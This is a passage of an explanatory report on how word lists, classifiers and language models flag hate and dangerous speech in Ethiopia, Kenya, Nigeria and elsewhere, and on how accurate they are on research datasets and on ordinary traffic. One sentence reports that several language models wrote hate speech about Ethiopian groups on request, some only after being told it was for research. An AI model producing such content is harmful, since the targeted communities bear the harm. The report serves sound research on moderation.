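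The quality of a lexicon depends on who contributes to it. The researchers wanted young people of Somali or Arab descent in every community but could not recruit any Somalis for the survey or the focus groups. Only one Somali gave an interview, and three joined each of the checking groups, so Somalis could comment on a list others had drawn up but had little chance to propose terms. This was a serious gap in Mombasa, where the extremist group al-Shabaab had first recruited mainly among Somalis.

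PeaceTech Lab's *Social Media, Discrimination and Intolerance in South Africa* describes a later lexicon, made with the local organisation Media Monitoring Africa, that combined interviews and other qualitative research with analysis of social media. Real posts help show whether people use the listed words online and in what sense. But a lexicon contains only the terms its makers knew when they finished it, and speakers can invent new ones. Umati's monitors could record a new insult when they first saw it because they read whole posts rather than searching for words.

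## How software flags posts: word lists, classifiers and language models

Umati's six monitors read whole posts, but they could not read everything that Kenyans wrote online. Software can process far more. It collects posts, identifies the language of each, filters out those that look irrelevant, scores and ranks the rest, and then passes the highest-ranked posts to a person.

Suppose a man in Addis Ababa writes on Facebook, in Amharic except for one word in Latin letters: "The junta's children still live on our street. How long do we wait?" During the war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022, the Ethiopian government called the leaders of the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), then the region's ruling party, "the junta". Some people came to use the word for Tigrayans in general. A reader who knows this may take the post as a hint that neighbours should drive Tigrayan families out, although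 it contains no insult or violent verb.

Code for Africa, a network of journalists and technologists, built a system for Ethiopia's general election of 1 June 2026. Its *Executive Dashboard* describes how the system combines the results of a word list, a classifier and a language model. The page is on a development site, where programmers test their work, and different versions of it show different figures, so it is a better guide to how such systems work than to what the network's analysts relied on.

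### What a program can collect

Software can flag a post only if it can access it. In 2012, Umati's monitors searched Facebook statuses with Open Status Search and tweets with Topsy, according to iHub. Such searches have become much harder. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, including a programme that had let academics download millions of posts a month. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and monitors had used to follow public Facebook pages and groups. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to academic and non-profit researchers whose applications are approved, and they must do most of their analysis inside a secure environment. A small group that wants to run its own classifier on Facebook posts may have to copy them by hand.

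Monitoring projects can still read public pages, but they can describe only what people say in public. Code for Africa's *Ethiopia electoral information and political landscape* (2026) cites individual posts on TikTok, Facebook and X, often with their view counts, and recommends that TikTok provide better access to data. The UN Development Programme's *eMonitor+*, which it has used in Mozambique, covers public social media and media websites and uses software to support human analysts.

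Private groups are mostly closed to these programs. A person can sometimes get in, and Umati's form had an option for posts in private Facebook groups. Encrypted chats are even harder to monitor, because on services such as WhatsApp only the sender and the recipients can read a message. The kidnapping rumours that preceded the killings in India circulated on WhatsApp. Monitors can ask members of a chat to forward what they receive, but what they see depends on who volunteers.

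Voice notes have to be transcribed before software can check their wording, and speech recognition works poorly in languages with few recordings. Some languages are rarely written. Speakers of Diola, in southern Senegal, use it on local radio but seldom write it, according to Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*. A program that processes only text would miss almost everything said in Diola.

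Nobody can count all the dangerous messages in these countries, so a project can estimate its recall only for the kinds of posts it can collect.

### Identifying the language

The program next decides which language a post is in, usually by comparing its letter sequences with those typical of each language. In Ethiopia the script only narrows the choice, because Amharic and Tigrinya share the Ge'ez script, while Oromo and English both use Latin letters. The invented post would probably count as Amharic. If the program then applied only the Amharic part of a word list, it would miss "junta" in Latin letters, which the dashboard lists under English.

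Word lists that use official spellings will also miss much of what people write in Senegal's six national languages. Schools long taught only in French, so few people follow the official spelling rules online, and Mbaye and colleagues describe the resulting texts as highly inconsistent. Four of the languages also have an Arabic-based script, and city dwellers mix a lot of French into their Wolof.

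Software may also identify a post's language but have no tool for analyzing it. Chala (2026), in *From Detection to Counterspeech*, tested three classifiers on Ethiopian posts. One was Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity but supports neither Amharic nor Oromo. Chala points out that a platform using such a tool would see no flags rather than an error message. In a summary table, a language the software cannot process looks the same as a language without hate speech. A monitoring project can avoid this mistake by reporting how many posts in each language its software could score.

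Translating posts into English first may not solve the problem. Chala gave Perspective English versions made by people, which ruled out errors by translation software, and it still found only about a tenth of the hate speech. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, warn that translation can strip out social and cultural meaning. "The junta's children" is a correct translation of the invented post, but a classifier trained on examples from English-speaking countries would miss its meaning.

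### Matching words

Programmers usually write the terms in a lexicon as regular expressions, patterns that can allow for different spellings and endings. A pattern can find "killing" as well as "kill", but a loose pattern for "war" will also match "award". In Amharic, prefixes meaning "of" and "from" attach to nouns, so a pattern that matches only the bare noun will miss those forms.

The format of a list's entries also affects which posts the software finds. One entry on the Ethiopian dashboard is "Maggot / Worm". A program that splits the entry at the slash will find posts containing either word, but one that searches for the exact entry will find only posts containing "Maggot / Worm" in full, which people are unlikely to type.

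People also change their spelling to avoid filters. Code for Africa found posts about protests against the election that used "g3noc\*de", "dr0ne-strikes" and "mass gr4ves". A program can turn digits back into letters before it searches, but it will need new rules for other changes in spelling. These posts accused the government of atrocities. Their spelling suggests that the writers expected a filter, but it is not evidence of incitement.

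Despite these weaknesses, lexicons are fast and cheap, they always give the same result for the same post, and a reviewer can see exactly which word triggered a flag. Anyone can correct a list in minutes.

### What a match on the Ethiopian dashboard establishes

The dashboard's list has 690 terms in English, Amharic and Oromo. It has no Tigrinya terms, although the war had been in Tigray. The system recorded 74,366 matches in 47,960 posts from three months, and 32,496 of the posts (68 percent) contained at least one listed term.

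| Term | Category on the dashboard | Severity | Harmless post that would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | Dehumanising | High | A notice about a lost pet |
| Joker | Dehumanising | Low | A film review |
| Annoying | Dehumanising | Low | A complaint about traffic |
| killer | Dehumanising | Critical | A report of an arrest |
| amhara | Ethnic identity | Medium | An appeal to protect Amhara civilians |
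| un | Cross-border geopolitical narratives | Medium | An announcement about UN food aid |

The list also has severe slurs and phrases that few people would use innocently. But it includes the names of ethnic groups, countries and religions, and common words match far more often than rare insults. Code for Africa's *Ethiopia Election Monitoring Dashboard*, which used another version of the list, with 1,335 terms, counted 70,717 matches in 30,214 posts. Five terms, "war", "tplf", "eritrea", "international" and "un", produced 41 percent of the matches. "Kill" produced 303, less than half a percent.

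The "100% precision" claimed in the dashboard's description for known high-risk terms means only that every post matching "dog" contains that word. In studies of hate speech, precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful or dangerous, which a word match cannot show. To estimate that share, analysts would have to read a random sample of the 32,496 posts and count the harmful ones. A sample of 400 would give the figure to within about five percentage points.

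Some of the matches that a reader might take for attacks are messages of sympathy. Code for Africa's report on the election quotes a comment on a video of a protest in London, "Stop killing Amhara people", which would count as a match because it contains the listed term "amhara". A third version of the dashboard, with 1,313 terms, puts Amhara at the top of its table of "most targeted entities" with 1,366 mentions, exactly the number of times the word "amhara" matched. The table therefore counts messages of sympathy for Amhara people together with attacks on them. The same version shows a "hit rate" of 5,455 percent, which is impossible and suggests that nobody had yet checked the page.

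A broad list can still help find posts about ethnic politics for other methods to sort. Here it does little to reduce the work. Someone reading all 47,960 posts over three months would read about 530 a day, and someone reading only the posts that match the list would still read about 360.

Reviewers also need to know why a term is on the list. In Mombasa, PeaceTech Lab had residents explain the context of each word, but Code for Africa's dashboard leaves the justification column blank for nearly all the terms it displays. It does explain an Amharic pun that changes the ruling party's name, Prosperity, into a vulgar word. Without that explanation, a reviewer could not tell that the term insults a party rather than an ethnic group.

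### How a classifier scores a post

Most current classifiers are transformers, neural networks that represent each word according to the words around it, so "dog" can count differently in an insult and in a notice about a pet. The classifier first splits the post into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network updates these numbers, and the last layer condenses them into one list that represents the whole post.

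Programmers usually start with a model that has already been trained on a lot of ordinary text. XLM-R, for example, learned by filling in hidden words in 2.5 terabytes of text in 100 languages. Only eight of those languages are African, according to *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025). The Ethiopian dashboard's classifier is based on AfroXLMR, a version that other researchers adapted to African languages. If a language was rare in the training text, the program tends to split its words into many meaningless fragments, which gives the model less information.

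The next stage is fine-tuning, in which programmers give the model posts that annotators have labelled, compare its answers with the labels, and adjust its internal numbers slightly to reduce the errors, repeating this many thousands of times. No ready-made version of AfroXLMR was available, so Chala fine-tuned it on AfriHate, a collection of labelled posts in 15 African languages, before testing it.

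The fine-tuned model gives each category a raw score, z. A formula called softmax converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(category) = e^z(category) ÷ sum of e^z over all categories

Suppose a post gets raw scores of 2.0 for hateful, 1.0 for abusive and 0.5 for neutral. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, and dividing each by their sum, 11.76, gives final scores of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. A program that chooses the highest score would label the post hateful, but one that flags only posts scoring above 0.7 would not flag it.

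A score of 0.63 means a 63 percent chance that a post is hateful only if reviewers find about 63 percent of posts with that score hateful. Many classifiers fail this test, especially on posts unlike their training data. Softmax scores add up to 1 even when the model cannot interpret a post, so a model can give a high score to a sentence in a language it was never trained on.

The invented post about the junta's children would probably get a low score for hate. Its other words are ordinary, and a classifier will treat "junta" as a warning only if the annotators labelled enough posts that used it against Tigrayans. A classifier trained on posts written before the war would have had no such examples. According to the dashboard's description, the model catches sarcasm and coded language, but only a test on posts containing them could show how often.

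### Giving a language model instructions

A language model needs few or no labelled examples. The user writes a prompt that explains the task, includes the post and asks for a label. The model scores every token that could come next, converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, and uses them to produce an answer. When the possible answers are "1" and "0", a program can use the probability of "1" like a classifier's score.

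The wording of the prompt determines what the model looks for. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on comments in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu in Latin letters. Its prompt defines toxic comments as those with hate speech, offensive language or harmful content, and allows only two answers, 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic. It tells the model to judge a mixed comment by its dominant tone and to give no explanation.

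Those instructions suit a study that compares models but would work badly for a conflict monitor. The model would label a rude remark about a politician as toxic, but could give a 0 to a long post that tells a community to leave in one sentence and is otherwise polite. It also cannot mark a post as uncertain or give a reason that a reviewer could check. A prompt for detecting dangerous speech would need to ask about the target group, the hallmarks of such speech and any call to act, and ask the model to quote the words that led to its answer. The quoted words help a reviewer find the relevant passage, although they may not show how the model reached its label.

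Adding examples to a prompt can make its definition of hate speech clearer. Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, wrote an English prompt that described hate speech by its target, its type (such as an insult or a threat) and its nature (such as a slur or irony). They added six labelled posts in the language being tested because they found that six worked best.

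For the invented post, the prompt would also need to explain that some Ethiopians use "junta" for Tigrayans. With that explanation, a model has a good chance of recognising the threat. Otherwise, it may take the word in its usual sense of a military government and classify the post as harmless. A model may have learned the local usage from its training data, but Hussen and colleagues note that the makers of several large models do not clearly document which languages the models cover, so a monitor has to test each one. Someone must also update the explanation when people change the code word.

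### Combining the methods

Code for Africa describes the last step of the dashboard's scoring as a weighted vote, in which the system calculates a weighted average of the methods' results. The description does not include the weights, so the table below uses invented ones, 0.3 for the word list, 0.3 for the classifier and 0.4 for the language model. The scores are also invented. The system flags a post if the average reaches 0.5.

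| Post | Word list | Classifier | Language model | Average | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The junta's children still live on our street"; prompt explains "junta" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Same post; prompt does not explain "junta" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | No |
| "Sudan's junta has closed the border" | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | No |
| Same threat as the first post, with a new code word | 0 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.40 | No |

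The average works well for the news about Sudan, because the classifier and the language model outweigh a meaningless match. With the new code word, the language model detects the threat from the rest of the sentence, but the other two methods pull the average below 0.5. Averaging can therefore miss the coded threats that the language model was included to detect.

Another rule is to flag a post whenever any method gives it a high score. This would catch the new code word, but with the dashboard's list it would also flag the 68 percent of posts that contain a listed term. The rule is impractical unless it counts word-list matches only for the few severe terms that have almost no innocent use.

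Combining methods helps most when they make different mistakes. A classifier and a language model that were both trained on very little Oromo text may mislabel the same Oromo posts, and their agreement would then give false confidence.

To save money, some systems run the methods in sequence and send the language model only posts that match the word list. These systems miss every post that the word list misses.

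### Setting the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous posts and raises more false alarms. Suppose a program scores 10,000 posts, of which 100 are dangerous. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Dangerous posts flagged | Dangerous posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 55 | 45 | 99 | 36% |
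| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 396 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 10 | 1,485 | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds 15 more dangerous posts but also produces 1,089 more false alarms. A better classifier would improve every row, but its users would still have to choose a threshold.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested models on 500 hateful and 500 harmless Amharic posts, and two of the models erred in opposite directions. Mistral-7B, a small open model, found all 500 hateful posts because it flagged nearly everything, including 486 of the harmless ones. A compressed version of the larger Mistral-13B flagged only 40 posts, of which 36 were hateful, so it missed the other 464 hateful posts. These were two different models, not one model at two thresholds, and both are now old. Reporting only recall would make the first model look perfect, while reporting only precision would favour the second.

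The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If a false alarm costs *a*, a missed post costs *b*, and the score *p* really is the probability that a post is dangerous, then flagging is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*. That means flagging posts for which

p > a ÷ (a + b)

If missing a dangerous post is 19 times as bad as having someone read a harmless one, the threshold should be 1/20, or 0.05. If the system deletes posts automatically and a wrongful deletion is as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 0.5. A single classifier may therefore need different thresholds for sending posts to a reader and for removing them.

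A small team often cannot read every post that scores above its ideal threshold, so it sorts the posts by score and works down the list until time runs out. In effect, the threshold then depends on the number of reviewers. Some teams also move a post up the list if it names a place, comes from an influential account or is spreading quickly. Speed and reach are useful signs of danger, but they favour posts that many people have already seen, and users can fake them.

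### Copies, bots and machine-written posts

One person with many accounts can distort monitors' estimates of how much hostile talk there is and whether it is increasing. In April 2026, Code for Africa found the same messages against the election on several Facebook pages, X accounts and TikTok videos. Its *Disinformation techniques used during June 2026 election* lists AI-generated content and "copypasta", text that users repeatedly copy and paste. Code for Africa's *UN Horn of Africa* (2026) concludes that "monetised" networks across several platforms increasingly sustain coordinated campaigns in Ethiopia.

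Identical posts may come from bots or from supporters of a cause copying its slogans. Signs of automation include accounts that post at all hours, were created on the same day, or publish the same text within seconds of one another. None of these signs is conclusive, and a monitor who can see only public posts may lack the data to check for them.

A program can easily find exact copies, and it can find near-copies by measuring how many words two posts share. The copies should stay in the data, because repetition can make a message more dangerous and coordinated posting is worth reporting. Reports should give the numbers of posts, different texts and accounts side by side, so that readers can see, for example, that 500 posts are one text from 12 accounts before they conclude that public anger is rising.

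Language models make coordinated campaigns harder to detect because they can write the same message in hundreds of different ways. A program that searches for copies would treat these posts as independent opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues asked five models to write hate speech about particular groups in Ethiopia, and all five complied. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3-8B did so only after being assured that the request was for research.

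Software that processes only text may miss attacks made through images and videos. In May 2026 a TikTok account posted AI-generated pictures that appeared to show three women candidates for the opposition party Ezema kissing in a nightclub. The caption asked the public to judge what the women were doing, and most of the attack was in the pictures. The first video drew only four interactions, so it may have done little harm, but a program that processed only captions could have missed a popular video just as easily.

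### The person at the end

A reviewer who sees only the invented post, its score and the matched word has hardly more context than the software. To judge the post, the reviewer also needs the replies, the author's earlier posts and some knowledge of the street or town. The post is urgent if the replies give an address, but it is not dangerous speech if the author is quoting a neighbour to condemn him.

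Reviewers' decisions can also be used to train the next version of the classifier, but reviewers usually judge only the posts that the current version flagged. The new version is then not trained on the dangerous posts that the old one missed. Having people also read a random sample of unflagged posts addresses this and gives an estimate of recall, but it is slow. At the 0.7 threshold in the example above, 45 of the 9,846 unflagged posts are dangerous, so a reviewer would read about 220 posts to find one.

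Platforms also send posts for review when users report them, and people can organise to exploit this. Chala describes rival Ethiopian groups that report posts in large numbers, sometimes because the posts break the rules and sometimes because they come from opponents. According to Chala, the platforms treat all these reports as the same kind of signal and use them to retrain their software. A classifier trained on them could penalise whichever group had fewer people reporting.

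## Tests of accuracy, on research datasets and on ordinary traffic

A team choosing between a word list, a classifier and a language model needs to know how often each is wrong. Researchers measure this by comparing the software's labels with those people gave the same posts. Most use research datasets, which they fill with hateful posts because a random sample would contain almost none. A few have paid for labels on random samples of ordinary traffic, meaning everything users post, and the same software does far worse on those samples.

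### AfriHate: fifteen African languages

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) presents labelled tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 African languages, including Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya, Somali, Swahili, Hausa and Kinyarwanda. Twitter's tools could recognise only Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team searched by keyword, hashtag, place and account. To find insults they did not already know, they asked social media influencers to have their followers submit some through an anonymous form. They also used PeaceTech Lab's lexicons. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers picked every tweet by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post abuse.

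Even with these methods, a trial round of labelling found few hateful tweets in some languages, partly because keywords change meaning from place to place. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a search for it also finds friendly messages. For eight of the languages, the team added a step in which annotators searched a pool of tweets for those likely to be hateful or abusive.

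Three or four native speakers then labelled each tweet as hate, abusive or neutral, and the majority decided the label. They also recorded the target of each hateful tweet. In Tigrinya, 2,251 of the 2,940 hateful tweets had a political target and 573 an ethnic one. Umati's monitors would have left out many of these political attacks, although political and ethnic targets are hard to separate in Ethiopia, where major parties represent ethnic groups.

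Annotator agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. The team used a version of kappa that assumes people choosing at random among three labels would agree a third of the time:

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3)

A kappa of 0.46 therefore means that two annotators gave the same label about 64 percent of the time, and 0.81 means about 87 percent. Agreement was highest mainly in languages where someone had already picked out the likely cases, and Muhammad and colleagues offer this as the explanation. Kinyarwanda speakers might agree less often on tweets chosen at random.

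### What the AfriHate scores hide

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so success with neutral tweets counts as much as success with hateful ones. Muhammad and colleagues report an average of 78 out of 100 for their best classifier, a version of AfroXLMR that they fine-tuned on all 15 languages together. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, scored about 62 with instructions alone and about 71 when the prompt included 20 labelled examples. The best open model they tested scored below 60.

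The table gives the F1 score for the hate category only, based on one run of the classifier and, for GPT-4o, one prompt with 20 examples.

| Language | Annotator agreement | Share of tweets labelled hate | Classifier's F1 on hate | GPT-4o's F1 on hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.55 | 19% | 88 | 80 |
| Tigrinya | 0.46 | 58% | 85 | 64 |
| Oromo | 0.63 | 46% | 80 | 73 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.81 | 27% | 79 | 82 |
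| Amharic | 0.63 | 45% | 78 | 68 |
| Hausa | 0.75 | 5% | 73 | 41 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.65 | 11% | 49 | 57 |
| Somali | 0.46 | 8% | 33 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 0.68 | 3% | 12 | 53 |

An average over all categories can hide poor performance on hateful tweets. For Somali, the classifier scored 72 overall in the team's main results and 61 in this run, but only 33 on hateful tweets. The Yoruba data contained only 150 hateful tweets, too few for the classifier to learn much, and GPT-4o did far better there.

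The share of hateful tweets in a dataset also affects the score. A program that labelled every tweet as hate would get an F1 of 73 on the Tigrinya data, where 58 percent of tweets are hateful, but about 15 on the Somali data. The classifier's 85 in Tigrinya is therefore less impressive than it appears, and it would not hold on a feed in which one tweet in several hundred is hateful.

Newer models handle these languages better, but unevenly. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 still did worse on average in 14 African languages than in English, though Gemini 2.0 sorted Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones. Those tests covered general skills such as translation and mathematics, not hate speech.

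### Datasets that look for violence

A score for detecting hate speech is weak evidence of whether software can recognise a call for violence. In *EkoHate*, Ilevbare, Alabi and colleagues (2024) collected 3,398 tweets and replies around the three leading candidates for governor of Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, in the 2023 election. With two labels, "normal" and "offensive", a fine-tuned classifier reached an F1 of 95.1. With four labels (normal, abusive, hateful and contemptuous), the F1 fell to 70.3. The two annotators had a kappa of only 0.43 before they met to settle their differences, and neither came from Lagos.

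The classifier often mistook hateful tweets for merely abusive ones. One of these tweets told someone to "Leave Lagos and return to Anambra", a state in the south-east, and added *omo werey*, an insult meaning a mad person. A classifier that treats this as ordinary abuse misses the demand to leave, the part a conflict monitor would most want to see. Umati gave its highest score for inflammatory content to calls to evict people because of their group.

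Other researchers have built datasets around violence between communities. In 2021, a picture that appeared to show a Quran in a Hindu temple spread on social media in Bangladesh during a Hindu festival. Crowds attacked 80 temples, and at least 150 people were injured. Khondoker, Taufik and colleagues (2025), in *How Effectively Can BERT Models Interpret Context*, trained classifiers to find Bengali comments that incite such violence, using 12,791 comments labelled by another team.

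These labels differ from those for hate speech because they classify a comment first by whether it is violent and then by whom the violence concerns. Violence is defined broadly and includes excusing or denying past mistreatment, even without an insult. A violent comment can target a religious group, an ethnic group, or people of a certain language or region. If it targets none of these, it is "noncommunal", as annotators labelled a comment saying that "these people" needed a beating. Under AfriHate's rules, such a comment would count as hate only if the target was a group.

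The annotators also labelled the form of each comment as demeaning people, expressing strong dislike, justifying mistreatment, or wishing to cause harm. Only the last is close to incitement. But some combinations of target and form had as few as one example, so Khondoker and colleagues trained their classifiers on the target alone. The classifiers can label a comment's target as religious or ethnic, but they cannot distinguish a wish to see people attacked from an insult.

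The team's best single classifier had a macro F1 of 0.60, and a vote among five classifiers reached 0.63. Labelling 1,794 more comments improved the results, but a larger version of the same model scored only 0.51. When the team reviewed 300 of the errors, the original label was wrong or doubtful in 54 of them. The test therefore counts some correct answers as errors, and the quality of the labels limits how precisely anyone can measure accuracy.

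Calls for violence are scarce even when researchers search for them. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, gathered examples of online abuse of women in Swahili, African French and Levantine Arabic by running tip lines with local organisations and searching X for abusive keywords. Of the 3,022 posts their annotators labelled, 68 had an agreed label of threat or incitement to violence.

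### A day on Twitter

Manuel Tonneau, a researcher at Oxford and the World Bank, has led three studies that tested software on ordinary traffic. One of them, *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used a random sample of 240,000 tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. The sample had 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, and 20,000 from each of India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three people labelled each tweet. On average 0.7 percent were hateful, with 1.7 percent in India, 0.3 percent in Nigeria and 0.2 percent in Kenya.

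The team measured average precision, which summarises a program's precision at every level of recall and so doesn't depend on one threshold. Across the programs and languages, it was 40 percent on existing research datasets and 9.4 percent on the random tweets. It was 87.2 percent on HateCheck, a set of short sentences that researchers wrote by hand to test abilities such as recognising a negated insult. A vendor who reported only the HateCheck figure would mislead buyers about how the software performs in use.

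On the Kenyan sample, the best program, Google's Perspective, had an average precision of 9.1 percent. That figure is uncertain because the sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, covered Nigeria in more depth. It collected 2.2 billion tweets from users who gave a Nigerian location and recruited annotators from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani communities. Its best classifiers had an average precision of 83 to 90 percent on tweets selected by keywords or software, but about 34 percent on 30,000 random tweets, of which only 49, or 0.16 percent, were hateful. GPT-3.5, prompted without a definition of hate speech, fell from 60 to 3 percent. A classifier trained on American posts scored 0.6 percent on the random tweets.

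Part of this fall is due to the lower share of hateful tweets in the Nigerian sample. A program that scored tweets at random would have an average precision equal to the base rate, which is about 50 percent on a set that is half hateful and 0.16 percent on the Nigerian sample. An average precision of 34 percent on that sample is therefore about 200 times better than chance, but it is still too low for automatic removal, since no threshold gave the Nigerian classifier both precision and recall above 50 percent.

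The programs also had trouble with material that is rare in research datasets. On HateDay, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, with swearing or personal insults but no attack on a group. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in every sample, by 19 to 1 in Portuguese, so mistaking even a small share of offensive tweets for hateful ones produces many false alarms.

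Software did better in languages and countries where the targets of hate in the research datasets matched those in ordinary traffic. Political hate, for example, was common in the random tweets but rare in the datasets that researchers use for training. The amount of labelled data made no clear difference. This is a reason for a monitoring group with a small budget to label a few thousand posts about the groups under threat in its own country instead of adding a large foreign dataset.

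### Tests of newer models

Most programs in those two studies are now old. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) enlarged the one-day sample to 540,000 tweets and added GPT-5.1, released by OpenAI in late 2025, to the programs tested. They gave it instructions but no labelled examples. It found a high share of the hateful tweets only by flagging many harmless ones. The trained classifiers had the same weakness, and all the programs did worst in non-European languages. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but none of the tests described here covered them.

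This team counted tweets as hateful only if they broke Twitter's own policy, and found that 0.29 percent did, a lower share than in HateDay. Violent hate speech made up 0.025 percent of tweets.

High agreement among annotators can hide disagreement about the rare cases. On HateDay, all three annotators gave the same label to 93.4 percent of tweets, but most tweets were plainly harmless. In one part of the 2026 sample, a majority labelled 254 tweets as hateful, but all three annotators agreed on only 103 of them. Software cannot match all three annotators on the other 151, because they disagreed with each other.

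Zhang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that OpenAI designed for moderation. On a Swahili test set where about 38 percent of posts were abusive, the larger version's precision (the share of flagged posts that were abusive) was 76 percent, but it missed 61 percent of the abusive posts. In French, its precision was 63 percent on a set where 45 percent of posts were abusive and 20 percent on a set where 3 percent were. The two French sets came from different sources, so the lower share of abusive posts may not explain the whole drop.

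A small amount of local data made a large difference. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual classifier on their own examples and older datasets, it detected 82 percent of the abusive Swahili posts. But it also flagged 75 percent of the harmless Swahili posts about women or gender minorities, so it had partly learned to recognise the subject instead of the abuse.

### How rarity produces false alarms

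A hypothetical example shows the effect of rarity. Suppose that people in one country publish 1,000,000 posts in a day, of which 200 incite violence. A program finds 80 percent of the inciting posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Inciting posts | Harmless posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 160 | 9,998 | 10,158 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 989,802 | 989,842 |

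Of the 10,158 flags, 160 are correct, so precision is 1.6 percent and about 62 of every 63 flags are false alarms. The assumed base rate is close to the 250 violent hateful tweets per million in the 2026 study. Not all such tweets incite anyone, and the share could be higher in a crisis.

On a research dataset where half the posts incite violence, the same program would be right about 99 percent of its flags and have an F1 of 88. In the day's traffic its F1 is 3. It makes errors at exactly the same rates in both cases. The general formula is:

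precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For half of its alarms to be correct, the program could wrongly flag only 160 of the 999,800 harmless posts. That is a false positive rate of 0.016 percent, about 62 times lower than the assumed rate. Better recall would hardly help, because at the assumed false positive rate, a program that found all 200 inciting posts would still have a precision of only 2 percent.

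The same software could also reach even odds that a flagged post is inciting if inciting posts made up 1.2 percent of what it screened. That could be true of a few hostile Facebook groups at a tense moment, although not of a whole country. Choosing where to look, as Umati's monitors did, can therefore improve precision more than replacing the classifier, but the project then misses what people say elsewhere.

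False alarms also distort the trend lines that many monitoring projects publish. If the number of inciting posts doubled from 200 to 400, the number of flags would rise from 10,158 to 10,316, or 1.6 percent, which would be hard to see on a chart. A 2 percent rise in total traffic, perhaps because of a football match, would increase the number of flags by more than that.

Because incitement is so rare, testing software on it is expensive. At this base rate, annotators would have to label about 500,000 random posts to find 100 inciting ones. That is nearly the size of the 2026 study, which its team calls the largest manual labelling effort in hate speech research. Even in that study, one part of the sample covering India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States contained only eight violent hateful tweets. Estimates of how well software finds real calls for violence therefore come mostly from collections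 of posts that researchers assembled for the purpose.

### What ranking and human review change

A precision of 1.6 percent is too low for automatic deletion, but the flags can still help human reviewers find inciting posts. In the worked example, one in every 5,000 posts is inciting, compared with one in every 63 flagged posts. Reading all 10,158 flagged posts at half a minute each would take about 85 hours, or a day's work for 11 people.

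When a smaller team reads only the highest-scoring posts, the results depend on how highly the software ranks the dangerous ones. In the 2026 study, about half of the hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2 percent. On Nigerian Twitter, reading the top 1 percent, about 9,200 tweets a day, would have found 60 percent of the hateful tweets. By the study's figures, only about one in ten of the tweets read would have been hateful. Reading ten times as many would have raised the share of hateful tweets found only to 76 percent.

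HateDay reported less encouraging results. For most languages and countries, reviewers who read the top-ranked 1 percent of tweets would find 20 to 40 percent of the hateful ones, and to find more than 80 percent they would have to read at least a tenth of all tweets. In Kenya, a tenth was 19,300 tweets a day. The program in the worked example does better than any of these results, because it places 80 percent of the inciting posts in the top 1 percent.

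People who check flags also make mistakes, and these matter more when inciting posts are rare. If reviewers wrongly confirm 2 percent of the 9,998 false alarms, they will pass on about 200 harmless posts along with at most 160 inciting ones. Having a second person independently check each confirmed post would remove most of these errors. However, two reviewers who share a prejudice or a gap in knowledge will tend to make the same mistake, which is a reason to pair people from different communities.

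A language model can also serve as a second check. Suppose, again for illustration, that it keeps 90 percent of the inciting posts that the first program flagged and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then have 644 posts to read, which would take about five hours instead of 85. Of these, 144 would be inciting, a precision of 22 percent. But the language model would probably keep more than 5 percent of the harmless posts, because they resemble incitement closely enough for the first program to have flagged them.

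Large platforms could afford much more review than they provide. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators read tweets in order of a score combining hatefulness and early engagement. With the numbers of moderators Twitter had reported, the system would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. About 1,000 moderators would have greatly reduced engagement with hateful tweets in German, but Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many. Preventing 80 percent of engagement with hate in English would have cost about 1.3 percent of Twitter's annual revenue. The simulation covered only text, from a single day before Twitter was sold, so the cost today could differ.

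### Common errors

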